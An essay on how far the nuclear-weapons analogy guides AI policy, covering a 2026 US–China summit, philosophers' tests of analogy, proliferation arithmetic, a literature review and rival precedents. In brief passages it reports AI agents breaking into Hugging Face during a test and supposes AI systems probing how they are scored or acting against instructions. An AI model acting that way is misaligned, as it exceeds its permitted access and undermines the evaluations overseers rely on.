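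Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The agreement he described goes well beyond the 2024 promise about nuclear launches. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump rejected global regulation of AI at the same summit, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

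The incident channel has a better nuclear precedent than any of the larger schemes. In 1963, after a crisis in which messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line. This required no inspections because neither side had to give up a weapon or reveal a secret. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, calls an AI hotline "a step in the right direction", but asks how either government could convince the other that a break-in to its infrastructure by AI agents was an accident. A call would help only if the other side believed the explanation, and a government might have to support it with records of what its companies' agents had done. Sharing those records could expose secrets, as an inspection could.

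The Straits Times also quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked who would be at each end of the line and whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to allow such talks, but considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

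## What an analogy can prove, and what this one does to judgement

People who propose an AI hotline, an AI inspectorate or a treaty on chips usually argue by analogy that these could help with AI because similar measures helped with nuclear weapons. Some people draw on the same history to call for a race and others to call for joint control, so at least some of these arguments must be weaker than they look, and philosophers have worked out ways to tell which.

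### How the argument works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the basic form of an argument by analogy. Two cases, a source and a target, share some known features. The source also has a further feature, and the conclusion is that the target plausibly has it too. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shared with the electrical "fluid" in his laboratory, including its crooked path and its power to melt metal. He knew that metal points attracted the fluid, but not whether they attracted lightning. The long list made him think it probable enough to deserve an experiment.

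Counting similarities isn't enough, however. The relation "same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "same length as" among lines. Swans of the same colour are often found in groups, but nobody would conclude that lines of the same length are too. A closer similarity can even weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that Mars might support simple life. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today, but it was more likely to support life then because cold makes life harder to sustain. Similarly, governments are eager to have both nuclear weapons and AI, which makes both harder to contain. AI would be easier to contain if it resembled the bomb less in this respect.

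The philosopher Mary Hesse argued in 1966 that the strength of an analogy depends most on how features are connected within each case. She required the shared features to be causally related to the feature in the conclusion, and she rejected an analogy if the two cases differed in something essential to that relation. For example, physicists once modelled heat as a flowing fluid, but a fluid is conserved as it flows and heat turned out not to be. Hesse also required similarities that people could observe directly, which would rule out every analogy in mathematics. Franklin's prediction would fail her causal test, since he knew of no cause linking his twelve similarities to the thirteenth.

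Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, relaxes these requirements to two. The source must have a clear connection, which he calls the prior association, between the shared features and the conclusion. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no known difference that would break it. One of his examples is the conjecture that a cube has the largest volume of any box with a given surface area, based on the fact that a square has the largest area of any rectangle with a given perimeter. To judge the conjecture, a mathematician would write out the proof for rectangles, find the assumptions it uses and check whether each has a counterpart in three dimensions, ignoring any difference that doesn't affect those assumptions.

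By this standard, the fact that a bomb is made of metal and an AI model of numbers does not settle whether the analogy holds. The psychologist Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, likewise defines an analogy by a shared system of relations, whether or not the things related look alike. Comparing chips to uranium therefore depends on whether they play the same role in the explanation.

The test also depends on whether the analogy is meant to make a conclusion probable or only to show that an idea deserves investigation. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because they resemble the earth in several ways. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected the argument because people knew so little about the planets, while the twentieth-century philosopher Susan Stebbing found it suggestive because Reid claimed so little. Someone who says that governments should look into inspecting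 AI because they inspect nuclear plants is making a similarly modest claim, but predicting that inspections would keep the number of AI powers below ten requires much better evidence.

### Slowing the spread

One inference from the analogy is that governments can slow the spread of AI because they slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Nine states have the bomb, far fewer than President Kennedy feared. Nuclear technology and AI are both dangerous, have civilian uses and depend on a scarce ingredient. Bartha's method is to write out how scarcity slowed the spread of the bomb, then check whether each step also applies to AI. The answer is different for training a frontier model than for obtaining one that someone else has trained.

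| Step in the nuclear case | Training a frontier model | Obtaining a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Every bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium | Every frontier training run needs many advanced chips | The new owner needs the file and far fewer chips |
| Each new nuclear state has to produce or acquire its own material | Each new developer has to buy or rent its own computing power | The new owner skips the training altogether |
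| The plants are large and take years to build, so others may notice | The data centres are large, so others may notice | A download can take a few hours and nothing goes missing |
| Other states have time to refuse supplies, threaten or bargain | Other states can refuse to sell chips | Nobody can withhold a file that is already public |

Every step in the explanation for the bomb's slow spread has a rough counterpart in training AI models, though rented chips and better algorithms weaken the comparison. For finished models, the explanation fails at the second step. The bomb spread slowly partly because every new owner had to repeat the hardest part of the work, and someone who copies a finished model does not have to do that.

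Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 groups want a dangerous technology and each has a 5% chance per year of mastering it alone. After five years, between four and five groups would have it on average. If controls halved the annual chance to 2.5%, the average would fall to about 2.4, so the controls would prevent nearly half the spread. Now suppose that the first group to succeed publishes the result and the others can all run it. Without controls, there is a 99% chance that all 20 groups have the technology within five years. With the same controls, the chance is still 92%. A policy that worked well against the bomb would therefore do little to limit a technology that can be shared this way.

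Developers can restore part of the missing link by keeping their weights secret and secure. The second calculation applies only once somebody publishes a dangerous model or steals and shares it. So the nuclear record gives some support to the narrower conclusion that governments could slow the spread of AI while advanced chips stay scarce and the weights of dangerous models do not leak. The nuclear system never had to meet the last condition, so its history doesn't show how to.

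The connection in the nuclear case is also less certain than the table implies. If American pressure was the main reason countries did not build the bomb, as the *Foreign Affairs* essay that Minval Politika translated suggests for some of them, scarce material may matter less to the argument than whether Washington has similar power over countries that want AI. We cannot observe how the Cold War would have gone without the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hatz notes that the historians in her review raise this difficulty themselves: Ord says history offers no direct comparison with what would otherwise have happened, and Zaidi and Dafoe say they are generalising from one case.

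### Forty-three attempts to draw lessons

Predicting that a nuclear policy would work for AI is one use of the comparison, and Hatz's review is the best evidence on the others. She searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language works, using terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation". She then read titles, abstracts and introductions and followed up the references. She excluded works that didn't engage closely with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendation about AI, or only proposed extending existing agreements to a particular use of AI. This left 43 works. A short article dismissing the comparison would probably not have qualified, so the selection leans towards writers who found the nuclear record useful.

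Hatz sorted the works by the problem they address: the early years of a powerful technology, security and strategy between states, international institutions and agreements, or safety regulation at home. The lessons are more varied than talk of Manhattan Projects suggests. Ding, who studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with Russia and China, found that sharing complex safety technology takes a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Trout examined nuclear liability law as a model for AI disasters. Such laws often make a plant's operator liable for accidents, cap what it has to pay and require it to carry insurance. Boudreaux and colleagues argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed because the superpowers were by then vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb. They doubt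 that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance would look like.

Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can often be useful even if AI isn't very similar to nuclear technology. Writers can adapt the vocabulary nuclear strategists developed to describe rivalry under extreme danger, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they turned mutual assured destruction into mutual assured AI malfunction. They can also treat failed nuclear policies as warnings. And because governments seriously discussed international ownership of atomic energy in 1946, scholars can propose something as drastic for AI without seeming absurd. Hatz concludes that critics who list the differences between the two technologies have overlooked these uses. *A causal approach to analogy*, by the philosopher Pietsch, distinguishes predictive from conceptual reasoning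 by analogy, which helps to explain how a borrowed concept can make a question clearer even if it doesn't help predict anything.

She is largely right about vocabulary and imagination, but old terms can carry old assumptions. "Deterrence", for example, suggests a known attacker, whereas covert sabotage hides who the attacker is. A precedent such as the Baruch Plan also supports only discussing a radical idea, not adopting it.

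A warning based on an analogy needs more similarity between the two cases than Hatz allows. Anyone who says an AI plan will fail because the Baruch Plan failed is also making a prediction, which has to pass Bartha's test. Boudreaux and colleagues' version passes fairly well. They think the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and any rival would have the same reason to reject an AI plan that seemed designed for that purpose. But if the plan failed mainly because Stalin wanted his own bomb on any terms, the lesson for AI would depend on whether China's leaders feel the same way about superintelligence. Hatz's view is more convincing when the warning is based on a difference, as when scholars conclude that a method for tracking uranium would not work on software.

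### When officials reach for a precedent

Officials often have to use analogies in a hurry, without the qualifications a scholar could add. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American leaders decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965. He argued that they used historical precedents to work out what kind of problem they faced, what was at stake and which options would succeed, as well as to justify decisions to the public. The Korean War was especially influential. Officials who compared Vietnam to Korea saw an invasion from the north that American troops could stop. George Ball, a senior diplomat, pointed out the differences between the two wars and cited France's 1954 defeat in Vietnam as a warning, but he failed to persuade them. Khong found that leaders tend to pick precedents for their surface similarities and keep using them even after others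 point out differences.

The nuclear comparison could mislead officials in the same way, because it supplies answers to all of Khong's questions at once: the problem is a weapon, national survival is at stake, and the options are to race, deter or inspect. An official who accepts those answers may not ask whether AI is also an office tool that thousands of companies depend on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns that a misleading analogy can become entrenched because researchers who accept it collect data that fit it. For instance, governments that treat AI as an arms race will count chips and compare their rivals' models, and may learn much less about accidents at home.

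So far, though, officials seem to have borrowed nuclear names more often than nuclear policies, as Trump did when he likened the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project. Hatz thinks scholars should keep examining the comparison because politicians are fond of it. That seems sensible, since officials will keep using it regardless, but Ball's experience suggests that careful objections may come too late.

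A speaker also can't control what others infer from the comparison. Amodei used it to argue against selling chips to China. When Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon in early 2026 over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the technology analyst Ben Thompson used it against the company, writing that if a private firm built nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the armed forces, the United States would have good reason to destroy it. The podcaster Wiblin calls this the most influential version of the argument that Anthropic was foolish to resist. Aschenbrenner made a similar argument in 2024, comparing leaving superintelligence to a start-up with letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

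In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Patel (2026), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, rejects Thompson's inference. He agrees that no government would let the only company able to build nuclear weapons veto their use. But he argues that AI has thousands of uses, unlike a bomb, which does one thing, and that the Pentagon could turn to half a dozen of Anthropic's competitors. In Bartha's terms, Patel denies that the reasons for a state monopoly on the bomb carry over to AI. His point about competitors would no longer hold if one company pulled far ahead of the rest.

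Anthropic suggests in its safety roadmap, which Patel quotes, that rules for the most advanced AI may need to resemble those for "nuclear energy or financial regulation". Private companies own many American nuclear power stations and operate them under licence, so this comparison, unlike Thompson's, leaves Anthropic in business. Patel objects to it because he fears that officials would stretch terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" to punish companies whose models refuse improper orders.

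None of this measures how the comparison changes people's minds. The warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the comparison encourages all-or-nothing thinking is an argument from Cold War history, and Hatz's review covers what scholars write, which is weak evidence of how their readers respond. An experiment could give three randomly chosen groups the same account of an AI danger, one with a nuclear comparison, one with a comparison to electricity and one with neither, and then ask which policies they support. If the nuclear group wanted both a bigger military AI programme and a stricter treaty, the comparison would be making action seem more urgent without favouring a particular policy. Officials would be better subjects than the general public, but harder to recruit.

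### Electricity, industry and the bomb

One way to counter a dominant analogy is to apply others to the same questions. Hatz cites a 2023 catalogue by the researcher Matthijs Maas that includes fire, first contact with aliens, climate change and the human brain. Gibbons refers to more than fifty comparisons and writes that the nuclear one "appears to have won out" over them. Electricity and the Industrial Revolution are the most serious alternatives.

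| Question | Nuclear weapons | Electricity | Industrial Revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should control it? | Governments, perhaps with international inspectors | Companies that meet safety standards | Private owners, with bans on particular uses |
| How soon does it change the world? | As soon as somebody succeeds | Over decades, as people reorganise their work | Over decades, with upheavals along the way |
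| Which harms stand out? | Mass death and war | Accidents and unequal access | Lost livelihoods, shifts of power and mechanised war |
| What is easy to miss? | Everyday benefits, copying and commercial pressure | Loss of control and deliberate attack | A disaster too fast or too large to learn from |

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for the slower precedents in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform mental work as earlier inventions transformed physical work, perhaps on the scale of electricity, and Narayanan told Persuasion that by "normal" they do not mean boring. But they doubt that a powerful invention must have sudden effects, because people and organisations take time to adapt to it. They would therefore rather make society resilient to AI's failures than try to stop AI from spreading. Horowitz and Kahn express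 a similar preference in AI Frontiers, complaining that the nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector.

Economic history partly supports the view that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did. Steam did little for productivity at first, and an IMF (2025) article says that anyone who expects an immediate payoff from a new technology is too optimistic. But it also finds that computers and communications technology raised productivity faster than steam had, and suggests that societies have become better at using new inventions. AI might then spread faster than electricity did. Slow adoption would also offer little protection from a danger that doesn't depend on adoption. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used them for that purpose. Electricity is a particularly poor guide to loss of control, because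 a power station can't try to find out how it is being scored, as an AI system can.

Patel prefers to compare AI with industrialisation. Factories eventually produced chemical weapons and bombers, he argues, but free societies banned or regulated particular weapons and uses without giving the government control of all manufacturing. He wants the same for AI, with bans on acts such as cyberattacks and laws against government abuse. But industrialisation also produced the atomic bomb, which he mentions, and governments took custody of those weapons and restricted the materials rather than rely on bans on misuse. His precedent is therefore compatible with very strict control of a few AI systems if they prove dangerous enough. A ban on an end use also depends on there being a user whom the law can deter, and there may be no such person when a model acts against everyone's instructions.

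Other writers see the Industrial Revolution as a warning. The Atlantic Council's *Mythos, not the Iran war, is the most significant geopolitical warning* compares AI with the industrial upheaval of the late nineteenth century, which led to mass politics, mass warfare and eventually two world wars, and warns that leaders have less time to adapt now. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), Brian Merchant describes AI as the latest episode in a struggle in which employers use machines to weaken workers. Someone who compares AI only with nuclear weapons would probably miss that harm, because it can happen without a malfunction or an enemy.

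Chakravorti (2026), in *Foreign Policy*, thinks people compare AI with electrification and the Industrial Revolution by reflex, and would do better to compare it with nuclear weapons. The parallels he cites are systemic risks, the need for coordination, and early years of brinkmanship, speculation and inadequate institutions. These are a good reason to use the nuclear record to study how governments behave in the first years of a dangerous technology. Inadequate institutions and speculation are less distinctive, because industrialisation also moved faster than the institutions of its time, and market speculation fits railways better than a secret US Army project.

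In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Tooze (2026) considers that financial difference decisive. He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market, whereas the AI boom rests on borrowed money and enormous private fortunes. A president could have cancelled the bomb without damaging anyone's pension, so a pause in AI may be harder to achieve than the nuclear record suggests. Tooze also suspects that people choose historical parallels because they know how the story ended. The arms race was frightening but managed, and people who talk about the Manhattan Project say less about Hiroshima. His suspicion fits some uses of the comparison better than others. It fits Yudkowsky and Soares poorly, because they use nuclear history to predict that everyone will die rather than to reassure.

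Writers can use more than one precedent. Amodei mentions both nuclear weapons and the Industrial Revolution in one sentence about how thoroughly AI could change policy. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) recommends using three comparisons together: nuclear technology for irreversible global risks, the Industrial Revolution for the reorganisation of work, and earlier computing for what stays the same. This works until two comparisons support opposite decisions. For example, comparing a powerful model to nuclear technology gives a company a reason to keep the model's weights secure, while comparing it to electricity gives a reason to publish them so that as many people as possible benefit. To settle the question, someone has to find out what harm a person could do with that particular model and how much of it defenders with the same model could prevent, which more comparisons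 can't show.
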